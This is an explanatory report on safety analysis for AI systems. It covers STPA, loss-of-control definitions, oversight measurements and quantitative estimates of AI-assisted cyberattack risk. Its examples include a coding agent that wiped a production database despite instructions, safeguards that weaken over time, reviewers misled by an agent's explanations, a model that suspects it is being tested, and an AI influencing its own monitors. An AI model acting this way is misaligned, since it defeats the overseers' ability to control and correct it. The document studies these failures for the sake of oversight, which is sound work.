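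The evidence is better for another of their conclusions, that STPA-Sec leads attackers to consider the whole system. By a rough count, only five of the 20 named attacks directly target an AI model. The others include radio jamming, draining a drone's battery and overwhelming the operator with alerts. Researchers at the same institute had earlier criticised teams that attack generative AI for concentrating on the model and overlooking real-world harm. Red's list doesn't have that fault, although a Red team without STPA-Sec might also have thought of jamming.

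The 11 surprises were probably the exercise's most useful product, because Blue learned about them before anyone built anything. An organisation that finds STPA too demanding could still have a second group try to defeat its safeguards on paper.

### Adapting STPA to other kinds of AI

The drone exercise involved a single system. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies the handbook's steps to three very different systems to see whether STPA suits AI more generally. The first is a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second, in Canada, uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, with no human approving each dose. In the third, artists use image generators to draft storyboards.

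The four steps worked for all three systems, but the researchers adapted them and published the result as a guideline called PHASE.

In the first step, they counted losses of privacy, creativity and diversity alongside injuries and wasted time. This differs from how STPA is usually applied, but the handbook already allows any loss that the people affected find unacceptable. They also drew the system's boundaries around activities such as collecting data, developing the model and using it. A boundary around the model alone would have helped little, because developers can choose the data and the design but have limited control over what the model learns from them.

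The control diagrams had to change because it is usually clear who commands whom in an aircraft, but it can be less clear in a system that contains AI. The sepsis warning is only advice if a doctor may ignore it, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the model in effect controls the doctor. The team therefore has to learn how people use the system in practice, and may need to draw the diagram more than once.

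The third step needed hardly any change, although whether a command was unsafe often depended more on social circumstances than on timing. In the fourth step, Rismani and colleagues added losses that arise when a system's abilities change after release but its safeguards stay the same. The handbook mentions rules that become inadequate over time, but a retrained model can also gain abilities that nobody planned for. The furniture shop should repeat the fourth step whenever its provider replaces the model.

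Even if the sepsis model is accurate enough to pass an audit, a baby may die if a doctor trusts the model too much or misunderstands the reason for an alarm, and orders the wrong test. An analyst can find this hazard only by examining the model and the doctor together, as STPA does.

The study is weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods would. One researcher carried out the main analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The researchers also compared STPA with FMEA, which examines how individual parts can fail, on the image generators. They found that STPA was more structured and took account of hazards from the surroundings, such as how a company organises its development work. This comparison favours STPA but covers only one of the three systems. A pilot with graduate students helped improve the guideline's wording. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge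 that three cases cannot represent all of AI and that none of theirs was an AI agent. The drone exercise is closer to the case of an agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

### Spyderisk's automatic chains

*Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments* (Senior and Taylor, 2025) describes a different way to extend analysis from cyber-physical systems to AI. Senior and Taylor are extending Spyderisk, a University of Southampton tool that starts from assets and automates much of the analysis.

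The user draws a system from ready-made parts, such as computers, data, networks and people. The software then searches the drawing for patterns stored in its knowledge base. Each pattern specifies which assets must be present, how they must be connected, what has to go wrong, and what happens as a result. In one of the new patterns, a training algorithm becomes unreliable if someone corrupts its training data.

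The consequence of one threat can be the cause of the next, so the software links them into chains:

corrupted training data → unreliable training → wrong model parameters → unreliable model → inaccurate predictions

A safeguard can break the chain. Here, developers could validate the model and discover the wrong parameters before anyone uses its predictions.

Spyderisk also calculates likelihoods. The user first enters how far each part of the system can be trusted. The software then works through the chains, raising the likelihood of a threat whenever it finds a more likely cause, until the likelihoods stop changing. ThreatFinderAI, the asset-based tool that a law firm tried, looks up threats to each asset but does not link them in this way.

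The main advantage of extending the knowledge base is that it already covered attacks on computers and networks. A team can trace a break-in at a hospital's database through to a model's unfair predictions without asking network specialists and data scientists to combine their findings. But the software can find only patterns that someone has stored. It would not find the diverted drone or the unreturned sofa unless an expert had already thought of that kind of problem, whereas a team using STPA has a reasonable chance of finding either from scratch.

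The work is also at an early stage. Senior and Taylor have focused on the accuracy and fairness of ordinary machine learning models and plan to add other types of AI later. They report no trial on a real AI system. For now, the tool's AI features are a promising way to check for known problems.

### What STPA costs

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA takes much less time and money than traditional methods of hazard analysis, and that in every comparison it found everything those methods found and more. They are not neutral, and they refer readers to presentations at workshops devoted to the method. However, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a paper about automating STPA, calls the method labour-intensive and treats its cost as the main obstacle to wider use.

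Both descriptions could be accurate. The handbook compares STPA with methods such as fault tree analysis, which engineers use on aircraft and power stations and which can be very expensive. A software team is more likely to compare STPA with a two-hour STRIDE session.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that each analysis takes "engineer-weeks", and report that Google found hundreds of scenarios that could have caused trouble. That is cheap for a company whose outages affect billions of people. For the furniture shop, which expected to lose about £1,200 a year to false refunds, two weeks of an engineer's time could cost more than the fraud. The shop could still check its one dangerous command, the refund, against the four ways a command can be unsafe, which should take an afternoon.

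Training staff to use STPA takes additional time and effort. Google began teaching it to its staff in 2021, and Holthaus describes several difficulties. Stories about spacecraft did not convince software engineers that the method applied to them. A two-day workshop on control diagrams was too short, mainly because participants struggled to choose the right level of detail. Its instructors also had to learn about seven unrelated systems at once. A three-day course on the whole method filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems.

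Google is now making short videos with templates so that engineers start analysing their own systems while they learn STPA. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of its engineers explain that the company is also adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. Google has plenty of money, in-house experts and a record of success with the method, so a smaller organisation should expect at least as much trouble adopting it.

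Language models might reduce the work, but they introduce hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed while the tool's own checks still show errors. A team using such a tool should treat its output as a draft and have someone who knows the system check the control diagram first, because mistakes there affect every later step.

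### Judgement and ranking

STPA's results also depend on the analysts, who decide which losses matter, where the system ends and what counts as a controller. Rismani and colleagues warn that analysts who are free to include social factors can also leave them out. They suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. This is good advice, but it multiplies the work required.

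A completed analysis may contain hundreds of scenarios, and STPA has no built-in way to rank them by likelihood. Each scenario leads back to a loss, so Leveson and Thomas recommend ranking scenarios by the importance of that loss. They distrust estimates of likelihood because people are bad at judging rare events and nobody can know the probability of a software flaw before the design exists. They have seen teams on real projects dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when there were plausible ways for them to happen.

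The objection is strongest for a new aircraft or power station, where one wrong guess can kill hundreds of people. It is weaker for a shop that can afford only three safeguards. A fraudulent email and a dishonest courier can both cost the shop money, so ranking by loss alone treats them as equal, even if fraudulent emails arrive every day and no courier has ever stolen anything.

Blue's partial answer in the drone exercise was to favour safeguards that work against several attacks. The shop's rule of paying only when the goods arrive would stop honest mistakes as well as many fraudulent emails, so it belongs near the top of the list however likely each one is. For the remaining scenarios, a team can add a separate rating, such as the points for an attacker's effort in the car industry's ISO/SAE 21434 standard. If the system is already in use, the team can also draw on evidence from it. The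 shop can count last month's suspicious emails, whereas Leveson and Thomas's engineers have no such records for an aircraft that hasn't been built yet.

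## Turning loss of control into hazards, duties and measurements

In extreme loss of control, people can no longer stop an AI system from doing serious harm. Nobody can count past cases of this the way the shop can count last month's suspicious emails. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that researchers could fully observe such an event only afterwards. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet cause one, and that there was too little evidence to say when they might. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found the scenarios weakly plausible but still recommended more research.

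Some organisations have to assess the risk anyway. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers of the most advanced models who follow the code must always assess four risks, including loss of control. Safety engineers have tried to make this assessment possible by replacing the question of whether a machine will escape with smaller questions, such as who can stop it and how quickly.

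### What counts as losing control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares existing definitions of loss of control. One of its examples is an AI coding tool that wiped a production database, although its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. Whether this counts as a loss of control depends on the definition used.

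| Source | What it covers | Does the wiped database count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Yes |
| US Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | A long list, including any system that acts contrary to its instructions | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | No, because people regained control easily |
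| Apollo Research | Three degrees, by severity and persistence | Yes, as a "deviation", the mildest degree |

Even the strictest of these is unclear about cases where control could be regained, but only at ruinous expense. In its summary of the report's 2026 edition, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes regaining control as expensive or even impossible, which suggests that a case still counts as loss of control if recovery is possible but expensive.

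An organisation can't assess a risk with such an unclear boundary. Suppose a company's coding agent deletes a database once a month, and staff restore it from a backup within the hour. Over a year, that counts as twelve losses of control under the EU definition and none under the International AI Safety Report's. Until the company picks a definition, it can't tell whether the problem is growing or whether a new safeguard has helped. Stix and colleagues worry that people will raise false alarms over minor failures and miss the early signs of a major one. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date".

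Apollo's three degrees come from a review of 130 works. The researchers found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail for a rough cost estimate. The mildest degree, "deviation", costs less than about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

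These names help in a policy debate, but they won't help most companies much. Deviation is the only degree that most companies are likely to experience, and none of the 12 scenarios is a deviation because each would cost at least $30 billion. The researchers also used the same cost estimate for severity and for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), so their graph can't distinguish a brief disaster from a smaller one that nobody can stop.

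Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the graph, is to look at where an organisation uses the system, how the system can affect the world, and what it has permission to do. An organisation can change all three today without knowing much about the model. The furniture shop, for example, would ask whether its chatbot needs a refund tool before arguing about the £50 limit.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most writers on loss of control never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If the shop's chatbot put so many errors in the order database that nobody could tell which refunds were due, the shop would have lost control of its money, even though staff could switch the chatbot off at any moment. This is a good reason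 to consider more than whether a system can be switched off, but the definition is too broad for a risk register. Chin and colleagues themselves say that loss of control in their sense has long existed.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues offer a definition that is easier to use, covering AI systems that a developer uses internally. Control is lost when people "can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse, or halt AI-mediated changes" to the company's code, infrastructure, testing or release process in time to prevent serious harm. Staff can test whether they can do each of these four things, and the time limit makes the test meaningful. The shop could replace "changes" with "refunds" and find out, for example, whether anyone checks the overnight list on a Sunday.

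### Prompts for each part of a control loop

Once a team has a definition, it needs to find ways control could fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for teams at the last step of STPA, where they look for the causes of unsafe commands. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) The paper describes a simple loop in which people supervise a system that contains an AI model. The loop includes the supervisors' decision rule and their picture of the process, both familiar from STPA, as well as an actuator that carries out commands, a sensor that returns information, and delays in both.

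In their hypothetical worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag any that suggest a bomb plot. The supervisors can change the agent's instructions, add search terms or take it out of service.

| Part of the loop | What the team asks | A possible answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Would we act if we saw a problem? | Supervisors depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using it despite its mistakes |
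| Picture of the process | Which of our beliefs about the AI may be wrong or out of date? | Suspects have changed their coded language, and the agent no longer understands it |
| Actuator | Will our command have the effect we want? | A new search term makes the agent flag far too many chats |
| Sensor | Does our feedback show how well the system is working? | The sampled chats make the agent look better than it is |
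| Delay | Could a command or a warning come too late? | An urgent update waits for testing and approval |

In the example for the second prompt, the suspects start using new code words, and the agent misses them. The supervisors believe it still detects threats as well as it did when they introduced it, so they leave it in service. In STPA's terms, a necessary command is missing. The hazard is a bomb threat that nobody has identified, and the loss is an explosion in a crowded place.

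The team next asks how the supervisors could find out. They read samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and they sometimes learn of a threat from another source and can check whether the agent caught it. The second method is probably better here, because someone who reads an unflagged chat may not know the new code words either. As a safeguard, the agency could require human analysts to read more of the chats whenever the agent misses a threat known from another source, until an update is ready. It could test this rule with invented chats and measure how long the analysts take to step in.

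Human intervention can also make matters worse. In another scenario, the agent discovers better signs of a plot than the terms on its supervisors' list. The supervisors notice that it is ignoring the list and order it to comply, which makes it worse at finding threats. A team that assumed intervention was always safe would miss this risk.

Barrett and colleagues don't cover the design and training of the model, groups of AI agents, AI that supervises other systems or advises the supervisors, or the managers and regulators above them. They also leave out people who deliberately undermine the system, so a security team would have to add STPA-Sec's questions about attackers. They don't compare their prompts with any other method, and some entries in their table are too vague to help. For example, one entry in the column for the AI characteristic behind each problem is just "Human error".

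### Duties without a named owner

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code and do research, so a model may be able to change the systems that train, test and monitor it. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces routes from this practice to loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues study the same setting. They describe a generic developer, based on public documents, that lets an AI agent work on its code. They assume that it already has sensible safeguards, including monitoring, restricted access and human review of the agent's code, and ask what could still go wrong. (Sean Fillingham worked on both this paper and Barrett and colleagues', so the two are not fully independent.)

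The first of their three methods is Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks whether a stated plan for controlling a system is complete. It normally starts from a document describing who makes decisions, which commands they can give and what feedback they receive. No leading AI developer publishes such a document, so the researchers compiled one from developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and current law. For each of 21 control relationships, they recorded who acts, what they do, which process they affect and how they learn the result. Where the sources named nobody, they left a blank and treated it as a finding. They also compared the plan with evidence such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and listed anything the evidence could not settle as a question for developers.

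The analysis produced about 50 points where the plan needed to be more complete or consistent. Public documents describe monitoring and code review in some detail, but are much vaguer about who sets the rules. Four duties had no named executor:

- keeping the policy on the model's access to sensitive resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the model's internal use and summarising it every quarter
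- pausing or restricting the model, or falling back on a weaker but more trusted one, if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent

California law requires the second and fourth duties. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned all four without saying so publicly. Developers that sign the EU Code should have recorded at least some of this, because the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to describe how they allocate responsibility for assessing and reducing such risks. A company can check its own assignments more easily than an outsider can, for example by asking three managers to write down separately who would pause the model tonight. If they give three different names, no one really holds that duty.

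The second finding is that developers say who can expand a model's use but not who can reduce it. A senior safety executive may approve temporary internal use before a full audit is complete, but the documents name nobody who can withdraw that approval. The researchers' table slightly undercuts this finding, because it gives the same executive a general power to restrict deployment. The third duty on the list still has a gap, because it is unclear who can pull back a model already in use and what evidence they would need.

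The sources also leave out who writes the rules that four automatic safeguards enforce, such as the list of commands an agent may run without approval. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so a company could make a hundred small exceptions to its rules, each reasonable on its own, without anyone noticing how much the agent can now do.

### How working safeguards drift

STPA, the second method, mostly found problems of timing and trust. For example, safety staff may rightly decide to stop an agent but do so too late because the warning was delayed or the approval procedure was slow. The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 such scenarios and group them into 35 types. They warn that this may have skewed the selection.

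The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), studies how a system can fail when every part is working normally. People's work varies because they are sometimes tired or rushed, and an AI agent's work varies too. An analyst using FRAM lists the activities in a system and records what each one needs and produces, including its inputs, resources, rules and time limits. Variation in one activity can spread to others that depend on its output. The analyst then asks what would happen if several activities were at the worse end of their acceptable range at once.

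Carlucci and colleagues model four main activities: a developer gives the agent a task, the agent writes code, reviewers decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team looks for anything suspicious. The company's rules affect all four, which leads to the first of their four patterns. In that pattern, staff weaken the safeguards over several months through decisions that each make sense by themselves: they grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules while the agent produces more and more code.

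When several safeguards drift at once, many more dangerous changes can get through. Suppose that three safeguards each miss one dangerous change in ten, and that their failures are independent. One dangerous change in 1,000 then gets past all three. If each safeguard starts to miss two in ten, eight in 1,000 get through. Safeguards that drift for the same reasons probably also miss the same changes, which would make the real figure higher.

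The second pattern occurs suddenly, when the company upgrades the model overnight but keeps monitoring settings that suited the old one. In the third, reviewers gradually come to judge the agent's work against its earlier code, tests and documentation, so any mistakes it tends to repeat become part of the standard. In the fourth, reviewers receive the agent's explanation together with its code, and even careful reviewers may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe. A company could have reviewers form a view of the code before they read the explanation, although the paper doesn't test this remedy.

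The researchers discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was an ordinary matter of software quality. These exclusions make the remaining four a little more credible, since they show that the method filters out some concerns.

### What to measure

Organisations need regular measurements to tell whether a safeguard still works, because a written policy can show only that it exists. The measurements in this table come from Carlucci and colleagues, and the warning signs are illustrative.

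| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Time from alert to action | The slowest responses take longer than the system would need to cause serious harm |
| Share of AI activity that monitoring covers | The share falls when another department starts using the agent |
| Amount of AI-written code compared with reviewers' capacity | The agent's output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same |
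| Quality of a sample of reviews | A second reviewer finds serious problems that the first one missed |
| Number and age of exceptions to the rules | Exceptions remain in force after the reason for them has gone |

A company that measures the time from alert to action should report the longest time as well as the average and median. If staff deal with nine alerts in five minutes each and the tenth takes 14 hours, the average is about an hour and a half and the median is five minutes. Readers can't tell from either figure that someone left an alert unanswered overnight. The company should also check the quality of the responses, because staff can shorten the times by closing alerts without reading them.

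Exceptions are the easiest to start with, even for a small organisation. Suppose the furniture shop raises its refund limit from £50 to £150 for the Christmas rush. In March, the higher limit is still in place because the manager who approved it never set an end date. A list of each exception's date, reason and owner would quickly reveal this. The shop could also make exceptions expire automatically unless someone renews them.

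Because some of these figures could help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers publish only totals or edited versions and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. They don't say what values would be acceptable, and nobody has yet shown that the measurements predict a loss of control. For now, a company can learn more from tracking changes in its own figures than from comparing them with another company's.

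Regular measurement is also becoming more important because tests before release are becoming harder to interpret. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's private reasoning raised the possibility that the model was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. A model whose reasoning includes this possibility may behave differently in ordinary use. The institute argues that developers should rely more on staged release, live data, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

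### How far to trust the findings

The findings about missing duties concern what companies publish, and some of the gaps might disappear if an auditor spent a day inside a company. The FRAM results are less well supported, because the method is meant for observing how people do their work and Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. The patterns are plausible, and similar drift occurs in other industries, but the study can't show that it is happening at any AI developer or how fast. The researchers don't rank their findings because the public record lacks the data they would need.

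They also accept that other analysts would probably have drawn the system differently and found different hazards. This is a serious limitation, given how little the teams in Tuma's STRIDE experiments agreed. It matters less for a finding such as a missing owner, which anyone can verify, than for a judgement about which pattern of drift is most dangerous.

A harder problem is that FRAM assumes variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. That assumption would fail if an AI agent deliberately worked against its safeguards. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute that takes its title from Leveson's book, explains that a capable AI system, unlike a valve, could in principle influence its monitoring, its developers and even its regulators. The essay therefore treats loss of control as partly a security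 problem, in which one breach can make the next easier. A developer should at least repeat the analysis treating the agent as an opponent, as STPA-Sec does with human attackers.

### Whether the model's aims are sound

None of these methods can establish whether a model is pursuing the goals its developer intended. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not attempt to address alignment. Some of their prompts have a team consider whether the AI might have different goals from the ones its supervisors assume, but the team needs other methods to find out. Chin and colleagues hold that control requires sufficiently aligned goals as well as a working control loop.

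Researchers who study models directly look for behaviour such as deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised attempts to gain resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers whether AI systems have abilities that could undermine human control, and how often and why they use them. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, earlier studies have not established which combination of behaviours would show that a system is approaching loss of control, and which behaviours are isolated failures in a particular test.

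This gap matters fairly little for the furniture shop. The shop can't inspect the model's aims, but its refund service pays only when goods have arrived, which limits the damage whatever those aims are. A developer whose model helps write its own tests and monitoring software can't rely on the same argument, because a model with unsound aims could weaken those safeguards. That developer needs evidence about the model's behaviour as well as a named person who can stop the model.

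## Estimating the likelihood and cost of a threat scenario

A manager who can pay for only a few safeguards needs to know roughly how often each loss would happen and what it would cost. A list of scenarios from STPA doesn't show this. Teams estimate both with methods ranging from coloured grids to computer simulations. The more elaborate methods make better use of good data but can't make up for missing data.

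### How a grid can rank threats wrongly

The usual tool is a grid, or risk matrix, with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. The team gives each threat a score for both and multiplies them. Suppose the furniture shop uses these bands:

| Score | Likelihood | Cost of one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once a year | Under £1,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 10 times a year | £1,000 to £10,000 |
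| 3 | More than 10 times a year | Over £10,000 |

The shop expects thirty false refunds a year at £40 each, so this threat scores 3 × 1 = 3. It also expects its chatbot to leak customers' addresses about once every two years, at a cost of £9,000 each time. The leak scores 1 × 2 = 2, so the grid ranks false refunds first. But the shop expects to lose an average of £4,500 a year to leaks and only £1,200 to false refunds. The scores show only the order of the bands, so multiplying them doesn't produce an amount of money.

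Threats with the same score can differ even more. A £1,100 loss that happens once in 20 years and a £9,900 loss that happens nine times in ten years both score 2, but the first costs £55 a year on average and the second £8,910. The grid also can't show whether a safeguard is worth buying. If a new check cut false refunds from thirty a year to fifteen, their score would still be 3.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, also covers risk indices, which multiply the factors that raise a risk and divide by those that lower it. An index has the same weakness as a grid if its factors are scores. A grid is still a quick way to discard obviously minor threats. The team can then estimate the rest in money.

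### FAIR: how often and how much

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used method in computer security, replaces scores with quantities. It divides a risk into how often a loss happens and how large the loss is. The frequency depends on how often someone tries and what share of attempts succeed. The size includes direct costs, such as staff time, and secondary costs from other people's reactions, such as lost customers or a regulator's fine.

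The address leak can serve as an example, with invented figures. If attackers try five times a year and succeed one time in ten, the shop has a leak every two years on average. Each leak costs £3,000 to investigate and repair, plus an average of £6,000 in fines and lost customers. The expected loss is 0.5 × £9,000, or £4,500 a year. If restricting what the order database returns cut the success rate to one in fifty, the expected loss would fall to £900 a year. The shop can then compare the £3,600 it would save each year with the price of adding the restriction.

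A team using FAIR has to supply its own numbers, but the framework shows which ones it can look up. The shop can count suspicious emails in its mail archive, but it mostly has to guess the size of a fine. It should therefore enter a range for the fine and check whether the decision changes across that range.

### Multiplying along a chain of steps

An attack on a larger company usually takes several steps, and it fails if any of them fails. The expected yearly loss is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the probability that every step succeeds, times the damage per success.

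All the figures in this example are invented. Twenty criminal groups each make five attempts a year. An attempt has a 0.3 chance of getting into the company's network, then a 0.5 chance of taking over an administrator's account, then a 0.4 chance of encrypting the company's files. Each successful attack does $2 million of damage. In millions of dollars, the expected yearly loss is

$$20 \times 5 \times (0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4) \times 2 = 12$$

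Six of the 100 attempts succeed, at a total cost of $12 million. If an AI tool raised the second probability by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected loss would also rise by 40%, to $16.8 million. A 40% rise in any other factor would have the same effect, so a defender can look for the factor that is cheapest to reduce.

Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it, so it applies only to attempts that have got that far. Of the 100 attempts, 30 get into the network and 15 of those take over an account, so the second probability is 15 out of 30, or 0.5. An expert who considered all 100 attempts would answer 0.15. The calculation would then count the 70 failed break-ins twice, and the estimated loss would drop to $3.6 million.

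Treating related steps as independent can cause the opposite error. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. On average, attackers pass each step half the time, so simple multiplication suggests that 25% of attempts pass both. The true figure is 41%, because the attackers who reach the second step are mostly the skilled ones. The correct conditional probability for that step is 0.82. In general, if $s_1$ to $s_n$ are successes at each step,

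$$P(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for making such estimates when attackers use AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Build a model of each one, with the number of attackers, their attempts, the steps of the attack and the damage.
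3. Estimate a baseline, the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Estimate how AI at each level of ability would change the numbers in the model.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by state hackers. It combines types of attacker, target and attack, then keeps the combinations that are realistic, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI. Because the nine scenarios were chosen partly for their likely benefit from AI, they can't show how much AI helps cybercrime as a whole.

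The second step divides each attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, leaving out any stage whose failure would not stop the attack. If attackers can try two independent routes at one stage, the model uses the chance that at least one works. If the routes have a 0.3 and 0.2 chance of working, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. Dividing a stage further makes it easier to match with a benchmark, but the more detailed model may leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate.

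The study's main example is a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data, encrypts the company's systems and demands payment. To estimate the number of such gangs, the researchers started with about 700 affiliates, the people and groups who carry out attacks with ransomware made by others. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten, that 80 of the 200 attacked companies of this size, that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that about ten of the 32 got in through software flaws. The result is uncertain because it rests on so many assumptions, and their range is from one gang to 40.

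| Part of the baseline | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$102 million** |

As a check, the researchers used these figures to estimate the total yearly ransom income of all affiliates. They got about $600 million, compared with reported ransom payments of $813 million worldwide in 2024. The total is therefore plausible, but the check can't validate the individual factors, because half as many attempts with twice the success rate would give the same total.

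The team also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer disputed all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

The fourth and fifth steps are the hardest to justify because they require estimating a model's effect on real crime from benchmarks, which only measure what it can do in a test. SaferAI first tried this in a pilot. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a single step, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware.

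The pilot used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The experts studied five puzzles, which had taken those teams from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve.

| AI available to the group | Chance of creating and deploying malware |
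|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Models at the time of the pilot | 30–35% |
| A model that solves all of Cybench | 40–65% |

Professional forecasters had supplied the 25% figure beforehand. If nothing else about the attack changed, the best model would multiply the expected loss by 1.6 to 2.6. But only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The researchers also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question, which shows how easily a question's wording can affect an estimate.

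The later cyber study used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, in which a model has to find, exploit or repair real software flaws. Some of the pairings between benchmarks and attack steps are weak. For example, the researchers used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles indicate how well a gang could encrypt files, though they accept that this is a poor fit. They also had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, which is central to phishing.

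Nine of the 43 invited experts took part, and they worked only on the ransomware scenario. For each number, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons online and revised their estimates separately. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, which is a lot of work for people with full-time jobs.

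For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so the researchers could compare them with those of the nine people.

### What the simulation found

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. In each round, all the values come from the same expert, so the simulation doesn't combine one expert's assumptions about the number of gangs with another's about their skill.

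Simulation helps because the most likely value can be far from the average. In the invented example, an average of $2 million in damage could come from nine attacks that cost $1 million each and one that costs $11 million. A team that used the most likely value, $1 million, would halve its estimate of the yearly loss.

These are the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario. There should be a 5% chance that the true value is below the low estimate and a 5% chance that it is above the high estimate.

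| AI available to the gangs | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is not directly comparable with the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two levels of AI, which fits the expectation that better models help attackers more. But the high estimates are about 100 to 200 times the low ones, so the table is too imprecise to use for setting a budget.

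The nine human experts predicted a much larger increase in losses from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs and the damage were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when a model multiplies the estimates. If three factors are each half as large, their product is one-eighth as large.

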